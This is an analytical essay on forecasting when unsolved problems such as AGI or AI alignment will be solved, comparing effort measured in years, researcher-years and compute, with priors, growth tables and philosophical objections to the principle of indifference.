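Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of papers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You of Epoch AI. He estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These two leading companies are a biased sample, and spending across the whole industry may have grown more slowly.

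Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for the training of leading language models since 2020. More than three quarters of the recent doublings in training compute therefore came from extra spending, compared with one in five in the earlier example of a laboratory whose spending doubled every seven years. Dollars and compute have recently been much closer to interchangeable as measures of effort than in that example.

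Statistics on compute mix up several quantities. Chip sales add to the world's computing capacity, measured in operations per second. Using that capacity produces operations, and a forecaster who measures effort in compute counts the total operations performed so far. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is the growth rate of quarterly additions to capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

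Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity itself grew 2.6-fold in a year. If no chips went out of use, chips less than a year old supply about 62% of that capacity. The formula gives 60% for 2.5-fold growth, but the 62% estimate doesn't depend on steady growth, because it comes from comparing capacity at two dates.

Growth has not been steady over the last few years. Quarterly chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023. When sales growth changes, capacity growth takes time to match it. Suppose sales had always grown sixfold a year and then slowed to 2.5-fold. Capacity would still grow 3.1-fold in the first year after the slowdown, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third, because the old stock of chips was small compared with current sales. Growth in the running total of operations would take even longer to slow. The real figures look similar. Epoch AI estimated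 in January 2026 that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than Li's latest figure.

Many of these AI chips are used to answer customers' questions rather than to try to solve open research problems. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute refers only to the size of single training runs at the leading companies. If each year's record run is five times the size of the last, the newest one accounts for 80% of all the compute ever used in record runs.

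Coefficient Giving uses the largest training run as a stand-in for all the compute used in AI research, because the total is harder to measure. This works only if record runs take a constant share of the total. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated OpenAI's compute for both experiments and training, but not for serving customers. They converted the company's spending into operations, with some guesswork about which chips it used and at what price, and found roughly exponential growth from 2018 to 2025. They too assume that training takes a fixed share of research compute. However, a record run's share of all AI compute cannot stay fixed at current growth rates. If record runs kept growing fivefold a year and AI computing capacity 2.6-fold, that share would nearly double every year, which could not last long.

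The table applies the formula to several of these rates as if each had always held. None of the rates for money and chips has held for long, so for those the table shows only how quickly such growth makes all earlier effort small by comparison.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share in last year | Share in last three years | Share in last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research effort | 4.3% | 16 years | 4% | 12% | 34% |
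| Chip research | 6.8% | 11 years | 6% | 18% | 48% |
| AI papers | 11.4% | 6 years | 10% | 28% | 66% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 6 months | 75% | 98% | over 99% |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 5 months | 80% | 99% | over 99% |

### What seventy years of failure amounts to

AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes the field seventy years old. If effort has grown by 11% a year throughout, the first 35 years produced only 2.5% of the researcher-years so far, and the whole history amounts to about ten years of work at today's staffing. Researchers have tried without success for seventy years, but for most of that time on a much smaller scale than today.

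How much this weakens the evidence from failure depends on the forecaster's prior. If she thinks every researcher-year had the same unknown chance of success, about 65% of her evidence comes from the last decade, because 65% of the researcher-years do. With a log-uniform prior, each decade of failure in a mature field growing at 11% rules out the same amount of her original probability, because each decade brings 1.5 doublings of total effort, even though it contains almost three times as much work as the decade before. The last decade contains about two thirds of the work but only about a ninth of the doublings since the end of the field's first year.

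The choice of measure also determines how much the forecaster should learn from recent failure. Between 2020 and 2026, the field's age rose from 64 to 70 years, about an eighth of a doubling. Total researcher-years at 11% growth rose by 0.9 of a doubling. Training compute for leading language models rose about 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI, which is 13 doublings. If AGI has still not arrived, a forecaster who counts years has learned almost nothing from the period, while one who counts training compute has seen a large part of her range ruled out. (Faster growth also brings the next doubling sooner, which affects the chance of future success.)

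### Start dates and starting amounts

An earlier start date adds very little to a total that has grown this fast. If AI research had begun in 1946 instead of 1956, again with 11% growth throughout, the extra decade would add only 0.04% to the researcher-years completed by 2026.

An earlier start adds much more to the number of doublings. From the end of the first year's work until 2026, total effort doubles 13.7 times if the field began in 1956 and 15.2 times if it began in 1946. The extra doublings don't change the forecast from a log-uniform prior with a fixed ceiling, because the floor has no effect once effort has passed it. They do matter to a forecaster who treats the chance of success per doubling as unknown and estimates it by counting failures. In Coefficient Giving's version with one imaginary success, an initial chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n doublings without success.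 If the forecaster gave the first doubling a 1 in 20 chance, the next one now has a 3.0% chance with the 1956 start and a 2.8% chance with the 1946 start.

An early start matters far more when the measure of effort grows slowly or not at all. Coefficient Giving considers the argument that the count should begin in 5000 BC because people have always tried to automate their work. With a starting chance of success of 1% per calendar year, moving the start from 1956 to 5000 BC cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Coefficient Giving considers this result misleading because an ancient year brought much less technological progress than a modern one.

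It therefore tries weighting each year by the world's population. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as much as 168 modern years, compared with 64 for the period from 1956 to 2020, and the forecast becomes 4.6%. The distant past still outweighs the recent decades because population grew slowly for most of history. Weighting each year by the percentage growth in world output, which is closer to counting doublings, makes the early period worth 220 modern years and lowers the forecast to 4.0%.

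Counting doublings also requires a starting amount above zero, much as a log-uniform prior needs a floor. There are infinitely many doublings between zero and the first hour of work, so if each had the same chance of success, success within that hour would be certain. The forecaster therefore has to choose a starting amount, and choosing one working hour instead of one researcher-year (2,000 hours) adds about 11 doublings.

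For compute, Coefficient Giving starts from what $1 would have bought in 1956, which it assumes was not enough to produce AGI. By 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, and the price of compute had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude. The compute used in the largest run had therefore doubled about 59 times from the 1956 starting amount. Starting from $100 instead removes nearly seven of those doublings, none of which produced AGI, but raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 by only about two percentage points.

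The starting amount matters even with a log-uniform prior if the forecaster doubts that the problem has a solution. In the earlier example, failure up to 1,000 units lowered her confidence that a solution exists from 80% to 67%. If she lowers the starting amount from 10 units to 1, a solvable problem would have had a 60% chance of being solved by now instead of 50%, so the same failure is stronger evidence that no solution exists. Her confidence falls to 62%, and the chance that the next doubling brings success falls from 10% to about 9%.

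## The chance of success in the next few years

The *yearly chance* is the probability of success in the coming year, given that nobody has succeeded so far. (Statisticians call its continuous form the hazard rate.) For the priors discussed here, it depends mainly on how the coming year's effort compares with all earlier effort. That comparison varies greatly depending on whether effort is measured in years, researchers or compute, so the yearly chance does too.

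### The yearly chance under each measure

Let T be the total effort so far, in any measure, and f the effort that the coming year will add. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success in that year is 1 − (T/(T + f))^α. As long as f is small compared with T, this is close to

αf/T

If effort is measured in calendar time, each year adds one unit of effort, so the chance of success in the next year is about α/T, where T is the age of the field in years. With α = 1, a seventy-year-old field has about a 1.4% chance. This chance falls as the field ages, but it takes another seventy years to halve.

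In a total that grows steadily, the coming year's share of effort is always the same. If the total grows by a fraction g each year, the chance is 1 − (1 + g)^(−α), or roughly

α ln(1 + g)

The logarithmic growth rate, γ = ln(1 + g), is 0.104 for a total that grows 11% a year and 0.916 for one that grows 2.5-fold a year. With α = 1 and 11% growth, the yearly chance of success is 9.9%, seven times the calendar figure, and it stays there for as long as the growth lasts. The field's total effort so far equals only about ten years of work at the present rate, so its chance of success is about that of a ten-year-old field that has never grown.

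The short formula is accurate only when the chance of success is small. With α = 1 and 2.5-fold growth, it gives 92%, while the exact figure is 60%.

For a log-uniform prior with ceiling y, the forecaster divides the logarithmic growth of the total by the logarithmic distance that remains:

ln(1 + g) / ln(y/T)

If total effort grows by a constant percentage each year, the chance of success in the next year is one divided by the number of years until the total reaches the ceiling. If that will take 20 years, the chance is 1 in 20 this year, 1 in 19 next year if this year fails, and so on. If effort is measured in calendar time instead, and T years have passed without success, the chance is ln((T + 1)/T), or about 1/T, divided by ln(ceiling/T), with the ceiling also in years.

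Counting effort instead of years raises the yearly chance of success only if the coming year's effort is above the field's historical average. For example, a seventy-year-old field might have 7,000 researcher-years behind it, an average of 100 a year, but only 20 researchers left. The coming year would add 1/350 to the field's total researcher-years but 1/70 to its age in calendar years. For the same α, counting researcher-years therefore gives a fifth of the chance that counting calendar years does.

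### A seventy-year-old field in three measures

Suppose people have worked on a problem for 70 years without solving it. Each year, total researcher-years grow 11% and total compute grows 2.5-fold, roughly in line with recent figures for AI papers and chip sales. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance of success within five years. She has no idea how hard the problem is, so she sets the ceiling of her log-uniform prior at 1,000 times the present total, in whichever unit she uses.

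In calendar time, the field's age goes from 70 to 75 years, so the chance of success in those five years is ln(75/70) / ln 1,000, which is 0.069 / 6.91, or 1.0%. In researcher-years, five years of growth multiply the total by 1.69, so the chance is ln 1.69 / ln 1,000, or 7.6%. In compute, the total rises 98-fold, and the chance is 66%.

The table gives these results (author's calculation) and those from a Pareto distribution whose shape parameter, α = 0.145, matches the log-uniform prior for the next unit of effort.

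| Measure | Growth of the total in five years | Five-year chance, log-uniform | Five-year chance, Pareto | Time until the total reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.07-fold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 69,930 years |
| Researcher-years | 1.69-fold | 7.6% | 7.3% | 66 years |
| Compute | 98-fold | 66% | 48% | 7.5 years |

Under the log-uniform prior, the choice of measure changes the answer by a factor of 66, far more than the choice of distribution does.

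### Moving the ceiling from one measure to another

The last column of the table shows that the forecaster wasn't equally ignorant each time, although she meant to be. Her ceiling on calendar time allows the problem to take until the field is 70,000 years old, while her ceiling on compute implies that someone is certain to solve it within seven and a half years. By then researchers will have put in only 2.2 times as much work as they have so far, so she is also claiming that the problem needs no more than that. Few people who say they have no idea how hard a problem is would accept that limit.

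To compare the measures fairly, she can choose one ceiling and convert it to the other measures along the expected growth path. Suppose she keeps the ceiling of 1,000 times today's researcher-years. The field reaches it in about 66 years, when total compute is 2.5^66, or about 10^26.3, times today's. With that as the compute ceiling, the five-year chance is ln 98 / ln 10^26.3, or 7.6%. This matches the answer in researcher-years because one total is a power of the other.

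Calendar time now gives a similar figure too. The field will be 136 years old when it reaches the ceiling, so the chance of success in the next five years is ln(75/70) / ln(136/70), or 10%. This is now the highest of the three figures, because a log-uniform prior on time puts more probability on earlier years. The original answers ranged from 1% to 66%, and nearly all of that spread came from differences in the ceilings.

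Converting α in the same way, from 0.145 in researcher-years to about 0.016 in compute, brings the Pareto figure for compute back down from 48% to 7.3%.

Translation also shows that the assumed growth path can't hold, because compute can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for 66 years. AI chips already draw billions of watts, and at today's efficiency, 10^26 times as much computing each year would need more power than a billion suns give off. The forecaster can still believe that the problem might need that much compute, but not that the world will have used it by the time researchers have done 1,000 times as much work.

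Suppose instead that the compute used per year grows 2.5-fold annually for ten more years and then 11% annually, like the number of researchers. When researcher-years reach their ceiling, total compute is only about 20 million times today's. The chance of success within five years is then 27% if effort is measured in compute, still well above the 7.6% if it is measured in researcher-years. The gap arises because more than half of the doublings of compute before the totals reach their ceilings fall in the first ten years, and a forecaster who thinks compute is what matters should expect success to be likelier then. Carelessly chosen ceilings don't explain the gap, because both totals now reach their ceilings on the same date.

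### When growth stops

In the extreme case, yearly effort stops growing altogether and stays level. At the moment growth stops, the total is worth 1/γ years of work at the rate then current. Each further year adds one more, so after k years the total is worth 1/γ + k years. Under a Pareto distribution, the yearly chance is then roughly

α / (1/γ + k)

If effort stops growing and continues at a constant rate, the yearly chance of success halves after 1/γ years, where γ is the earlier continuous growth rate. This takes about one year if effort is measured in compute that had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and about ten years if it is measured in researchers whose number had been growing 11% a year. Faster growth raises the yearly chance while it continues, but also makes the chance fall more steeply once it stops.

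The next table applies this to the example, again with α = 0.145 (author's calculation). It shows exact chances for the following year, so the compute column falls a little less steeply than it would under the short formula.

| Years of level effort completed | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth still continuing | 0.2% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 9.0% |
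| 1 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The figures in the columns get closer over time. Once effort is level, every measure grows by the same amount each year, so they differ only in how much past effort they include. After twenty years of level effort, compute and researcher-years give almost the same yearly chance.

If a forecaster measures effort in compute, the estimated chance of success depends heavily on when growth ends. The chance of success in the next ten years is 73% if growth continues throughout and 29% if it stops today. If the forecaster measures effort in researcher-years, the corresponding figures are 14% and 10%.

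The bounded prior behaves similarly until the total comes close to the ceiling, which takes far longer without growth. Total compute would take about 1,090 years to reach 1,000 times its present level, instead of seven and a half.

### Is AGI likeliest while inputs are growing?

Some AI forecasters use this reasoning to argue that AI is unusually likely to arrive this decade. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that "this is a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year", because developers were moving through the possible amounts of compute much faster than before. According to the figures he cited, the compute used for machine learning systems had grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952, and a little more than half of those came before 2010. Since then, he said,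 growth had been four times as fast as for most of the field's history.

Shulman's prior over the computation needed for AGI is close to log-uniform, with bounds based on biology. He thought AGI very unlikely with only as much computation as a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, and he thought it implausible that researchers would need as much as a brute-force rerun of evolution. He set the upper bound somewhat below that rerun because modern training methods avoid some of evolution's waste, such as repeatedly testing the same fatal mutation. He estimated that the current scale-up, over the next ten years or so, would cover about half of the remaining factors of ten, so he gave AGI about a one-half chance of arriving during it, assuming that people can build it at all.

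Under an exactly log-uniform prior, those figures imply a yearly chance of 5% at the start of the scale-up and 9% in its tenth year, if AGI has not arrived by then. If growth then returned to a quarter of its recent speed, the chance would drop to 2.5%.

This ceiling is better founded than "1,000 times the present total" because Shulman's reason for it is about compute itself. Someone who prefers to count researchers would have to explain why her own ceiling allows for more compute than evolution used. Shulman also took into account how close AGI looked. He said that in 2005 he would have lowered his estimate for the next five or ten years because he saw nothing that looked close to AGI. But his conclusion still depends on compute being the scarce input. If progress towards AGI is instead limited by ideas that depend on the number of researchers, rapid growth in compute raises the yearly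 chance much less.

Patel similarly argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the yearly probability of AGI would fall sharply after about 2030. He wrote that training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, but that limits on chips, power and money would end this growth by then. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements.

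The same essay gives some reason to doubt that the fall would be so steep. Patel thought the main obstacle was that AI systems could not learn on the job as people do. He saw no obvious way to build this ability into existing models, and he gave even odds that AI systems would have it by 2032. Finding a way may depend on researchers and experiments as much as on the size of training runs, and research can continue after training runs stop growing.

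*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also projects slower growth in compute and labour, but it includes forces that could offset the slowdown. AI systems may speed up AI research, and the length of the tasks they can complete may grow faster than exponentially. One of the forecasters gave mid-2027 as his 10% date, mid-2032 as his median and 2085 as his 90% date. These dates imply that the yearly chance of success, if it has not already happened, averages 11% between the first two dates and 3% between the last two. Shulman's argument predicts this kind of decline, although the forecaster lengthened his timelines mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data.

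### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. They measured progress by *time horizon*, a statistic from METR, a group that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

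Their model has two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, a number that represents the quality of the algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve at a rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use each year for experiments, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. It is Jones's equation with experimental compute in place of researchers. If E grows steadily, A settles into growth at λ/β times the rate of E. Both parts of the product then grow in proportion to compute.

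Time horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, so within the model one must be a power of the other. It follows that the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to that of compute, which is the study's main result. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon. For OpenAI, the two rates had been nearly equal.

Whitfill and colleagues also looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other. The models in each family differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. However, most of the time horizons were inferred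 from scores on other tests, there were only two families, and the lines flattened slightly at the top.

The study based its forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported. It assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that, after 2030, total compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

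AI systems then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They complete them with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed comes after the slowdown. If the slight flattening in the model families is real, the delays are even longer, and the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

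To turn this into a yearly chance, suppose a forecaster believes that AI will solve some problem once its time horizon is long enough, and she gives every doubling of time horizon the same chance of being enough. Time horizon is a power of compute in this model, so her belief is also log-uniform in compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the number of doublings each year, which halves the yearly chance.

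The proportional rule is less reliable if yearly compute stops growing completely. It implies that time horizon would stop growing at once, but the equation for algorithms still allows progress because researchers keep running experiments. With λ = 1, the equation makes A a power of all the experimental compute used so far, and after k years of level yearly compute, A's growth rate is proportional to 1/(1/γ + k). This is the same gradual decline as in the Pareto case. Whitfill and colleagues left this adjustment out because it takes only months while compute is growing quickly, but it would take much longer once growth had stopped.

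The model also leaves out labour, both human and artificial. When the study added human researchers, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The main model assumes that AI systems cannot set off rapid progress by improving their own software without more compute, and the results do not apply if they can. The AI Futures forecasters, who do model the automation of research, found a smaller effect, with slower projected growth in compute and human labour making their forecast for superhuman coding about one year later.

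The study's dates may also be too late. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, AI systems would pass more of the milestones before compute growth slows, so the slowdown would not delay those milestones. The faster pace is also a problem for the proportional rule, unless compute growth sped up to match. One AI Futures forecaster suggested that the pace increased because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning training from a small base. He expected the boost to fade once this training took up most of the compute.

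### An application to AI alignment research

The number of people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has grown quickly, and so has the funding. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, and that the technical workforce was growing 21% a year. He treated each organisation as if it had always been its present size, which overstates the early numbers and so probably understates the growth.

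*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a March 2026 essay, used his data and several estimates by AI models to put the work done so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a central figure of about 10,000. It compares this with the 15,000 to 30,000 person-years it took to make steam engines safe and the roughly 3.5 million for the Apollo programme, including the rocketry that led up to it. According to the essay, alignment is probably easier than Apollo. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a difficulty on Apollo's scale is still very possible.

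A log-uniform prior gives a yearly chance of success of ln 1.21 / ln 350, or 3.3%, if Apollo is the ceiling, the field has already put in 10,000 person-years, and growth is 21% a year. The uncertainty about past work hardly matters, since the low and high estimates give 2.8% and 3.9%. Lowering the ceiling to 30,000 person-years raises the yearly chance to 17%.

Measuring effort in money gives a different answer. The 2025 donations listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $0.57 billion, and those expected for 2026 to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. The main funders had given roughly $430 million by the end of 2024, according to the figures in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Donations in 2026 would therefore nearly triple the total, from about $1 billion to $2.85 billion. If the upper limit on the effort needed is the cost of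 Apollo, around $200 billion in today's money, the chance of success in 2026 alone would be 20%.

One year's chance of success is six times as high when effort is measured in dollars as when it is measured in person-years, even though both ceilings come from the same project. The dollar figure is hard to believe. If total funding kept nearly tripling each year, it would reach the $200 billion ceiling in about five years, but the workforce, growing at 21% a year, would by then have put in only about 26,000 person-years, which is on the scale of the steam engine rather than Apollo. Grants also often pay for several years of work, and part of the increase for 2026 comes from comparing unlike figures, because the largest funder's expected $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. Person-years are the better guide to what the field can do in the coming year, although they leave out compute and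 work done by AI systems.

Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that alignment has a single threshold. According to the March 2026 essay, perhaps 10% to 20% of the work is done, and most of the rest will probably consist of adding one precaution after another. If so, 3.3% is better read as the chance of finishing the work in the coming year than as the chance of making useful progress.

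## Whether ignorance can pick out the right measure

Two forecasters who both claim to know nothing about how hard a problem is can disagree about when someone will solve it because they count effort in different units. In the seventy-year-old field described earlier, a forecaster who counted researcher-years put the chance of success within five years at 7.6%. One who counted compute put it at 27% when compute growth was due to slow down, although they agreed on the year in which both totals would reach their ceilings. Ignorance can't justify both figures, because they contradict each other.

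The argument that it justifies neither has four premises:

1. We know nothing about the difficulty of the problem.
2. People who know nothing that favours one possibility over another should give both the same probability.
3. Difficulty varies continuously, so giving equal probabilities requires a scale that fixes which ranges of difficulty count as equally large.
4. Someone who knows nothing about the difficulty has no reason to prefer one scale to another.

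If all four are true, ignorance of the difficulty doesn't determine any probabilities.

The rule about equal probabilities is called the *principle of indifference*. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in tracing it to a memorandum Leibniz wrote in 1678. The principle is easy to apply to a die, because the six faces are the obvious cases to treat alike, but a range of difficulties has no obvious division into such cases.

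A defender of the log-uniform prior can deny part of the last premise. A forecaster who doesn't know the scale of the problem has a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, because switching from hours to years then doesn't change her belief. But this reason applies equally to the logarithm of researcher-years and to the logarithm of compute. To get a forecast from ignorance alone, the defender also has to show that ignorance is a reason to prefer one measure, or that the choice between them doesn't matter.

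### Cubes, wine and water

Van Fraassen's cube factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want the chance that a cube has a side of 1 cm or less. Spreading the probability evenly over side length gives 1/2. The same cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has faces of 1 square centimetre, so spreading the probability evenly over face area gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8.

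A log-uniform prior removes the conflict if the cubes have a smallest size. Suppose the sides are between 1 and 3 cm. The chance that a side is 2 cm or less is ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%. The areas range from 1 to 9 cm², which gives ln 4 / ln 9, and the volumes range from 1 to 27 cm³, which gives ln 8 / ln 27. Both equal 63%, because area and volume are powers of the side. Van Fraassen calls this a real success for the principle.

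He then gives an objection by the philosopher Peter Milne, based on an older puzzle about wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc of wine and at least 1 cc of water. A log-uniform prior on the amount of water gives a 27% chance that at least half the liquid is water, while one on the amount of wine gives 73% and one on the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. The answers differ because the amount of wine is 10 cc minus the amount of water, which is not a power of the amount of water. Taking logarithms makes powers and multiplication by a constant linear, but not addition or subtraction.

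Research budgets combine salaries and equipment, and the work on a problem is the sum of the work on its parts. Suppose a problem has two parts, and a forecaster puts an independent log-uniform prior from 10 to 1,000 researcher-years on each. The whole problem then needs between 20 and 2,000 researcher-years, with a 35% chance of needing no more than 200. If she had instead put a log-uniform prior on the whole problem over that range, the chance would have been 50%. Even with a single measure, then, ignorance about the parts is a different belief from ignorance about the whole.

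The rescue also fails when two effort measures grow at unrelated rates, because no power relation then connects their totals. In the earlier example, compute growth sped up halfway through the century. The priors on researcher-years and on compute covered the same dates, just as side length and area describe the same cubes, but the researcher-years prior put 50% of the probability in the second half of the century and the compute prior put 71% there.

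There is also a deeper difference from the cubes, which is that a cube's side determines its area, while the researcher-years a problem needs don't determine the compute it needs. Researcher-years and compute are linked only through how people spend money, so the link would change if the field bought twice as many computers next year. Forecasters who choose different measures therefore disagree about the factual question of which input brings success.

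### Jaynes and the symmetries of a problem

The physicist Jaynes defended a refined version of the principle of indifference, which requires probabilities to stay the same under any change that leaves the stated problem the same. The argument from changes of unit to the log-uniform prior has this form.

The method works well on Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century problem that Van Fraassen also discusses. A needle is dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. Treating every angle of the needle and every distance to the nearest line as equally likely gives a 1/π chance, about 32%, that the needle crosses a line, which matches experiments. We could instead describe the needle's direction by how far it extends at right angles to the lines. Treating every such length as equally likely gives a chance of 1/4. But nothing in the problem depends on which way the lines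 run, so turning the floor shouldn't change the probabilities. Of the two assumptions, only the one that makes all angles equally likely meets this requirement.

Jaynes applied the same method to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Three natural ways of choosing the chord give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, and Jaynes argued that only one answer, 1/2, stays the same when the circle moves or grows. He reported that an experiment confirmed this answer.

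Drory (2015) disputes that the answer is unique. He argues that what the symmetries require depends on how we imagine the chords being produced, and that they can yield any of Bertrand's three answers, given a suitable process. If he is right, the experiment confirmed an assumption about how people throw sticks.

For research effort, the method can produce conflicting priors. A forecaster who is ignorant of the scale in researcher-years, R, needs a density proportional to 1/R. If she is equally ignorant of the scale in compute, C, she needs a density proportional to 1/C. These densities express the same belief only if C is proportional to a power of R. Otherwise, she can't be ignorant of both scales at once in Jaynes's sense. She has to choose which symmetry to keep, and her ignorance gives her no grounds for the choice.

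Jaynes claimed less than his followers sometimes do. He accepted, in passages that Van Fraassen quotes or reports, that the wine-and-water puzzle remains ambiguous and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to fix a prior. He thought we make our ignorance precise by listing the changes that leave the problem the same. For an unsolved problem, making that list would require a view about which inputs matter.

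Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He holds that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every outcome that might or might not happen, even when one outcome is made up of others. A forecaster who knew nothing about difficulty would then have the same degree of belief in a difficulty between 10 and 20 units, in one between 20 and 40, and in one between 10 and 40. Probabilities can't behave like this unless all three are zero, because the last must be the sum of the other two.

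His argument explains why every attempt to represent ignorance by spreading probability evenly brings in an extra assumption. It is little help to a funder, who still has to choose a budget. But she can accept his conclusion about complete ignorance and reply that she isn't completely ignorant.

### How long will humanity last?

A dispute about human survival depends on the same choice of measure. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations, so he assumed only that he was seeing the Wall at a random moment in its existence. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of its lifetime, in which case it would stand for another third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years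 later, within that range.

At 95% confidence, the rule predicts a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott applied it to *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, and predicted that the species would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Sevilla and Erdil derived the same survival formula for an event that has never happened.

Gott assumes that every year of human history is equally likely to be the present one. But most people live in the centuries when the population is large, so a random person is much more likely to live in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age. Bostrom (2002) points out in *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott's rule therefore needs a "population clock" that advances by one with each birth. From about 60 billion births so far, he calculates a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births.

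Converting births to years requires a forecast of the population. Bostrom considers a world of 12 billion people who live for about 80 years, which means roughly 150 million births a year. The table compares counting in births with counting in years for that world.

| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Past so far | 200,000 years | 60 billion births |
| 95% interval for the future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 10 to 15,600 years |
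| Chance of lasting another 1,200 years | 99.4% | 25% |
| Chance of lasting another 7.8 million years | 2.5% | 0.005% |

The forecasts differ because the next year increases the age of the species by one part in 200,000 but the number of births by one part in 400. For the same reason, a forecaster who counts researcher-years instead of calendar years will assign a higher yearly chance of solving a problem in a growing field.

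Gott used both clocks in the same article. He counted years to predict how long the species would last, but he counted people to estimate the chance that humans will colonise the galaxy. He put that chance at about one in a billion, because colonisation would mean that he had been among the first billionth of all people. He notes that the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie had reached similar conclusions.

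Carter and Leslie also count births, but they start from whatever a person already believes about humanity's prospects. In Bostrom's example, there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and someone thinks the larger number is 95% likely. If she reasons as though she were chosen at random from all the humans who will ever live, she is 1,000 times as likely to be roughly the 60 billionth under the smaller total. Her probability for the smaller total therefore rises from 5% to 98%.

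Now suppose she instead treats herself as living in a random year. With 150 million births a year from now on, humanity lasts about 201,000 years in all under the smaller total and about 1.5 million under the larger. Living in this particular year is then about 7.6 times as likely under the smaller total, so her probability for that total rises to only 29%.

A reason to prefer births here is that people are the ones who ask how long humanity will last, so if the asker is a random draw from anything, she is a random draw from people. That is an assumption about how the observation came about, and ignorance alone can't justify it. It also leaves open who counts as a person. An article in Scientific American objects that widening the group delays the predicted end, so the forecast depends on an arbitrary boundary. Bostrom believes that the argument ultimately fails.

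### Ignorance of time alone

Even forecasters who count years disagree about what ignorance implies. The physicist Carlton Caves criticized Gott's rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He grants that half of all processes under way at a random moment are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this doesn't help predict how long a particular process will last once we know its age. A forecaster should then take her earlier belief about the process's total duration, T, and rule out durations shorter than its current age, as she does with effort for a problem that has resisted some amount of it.

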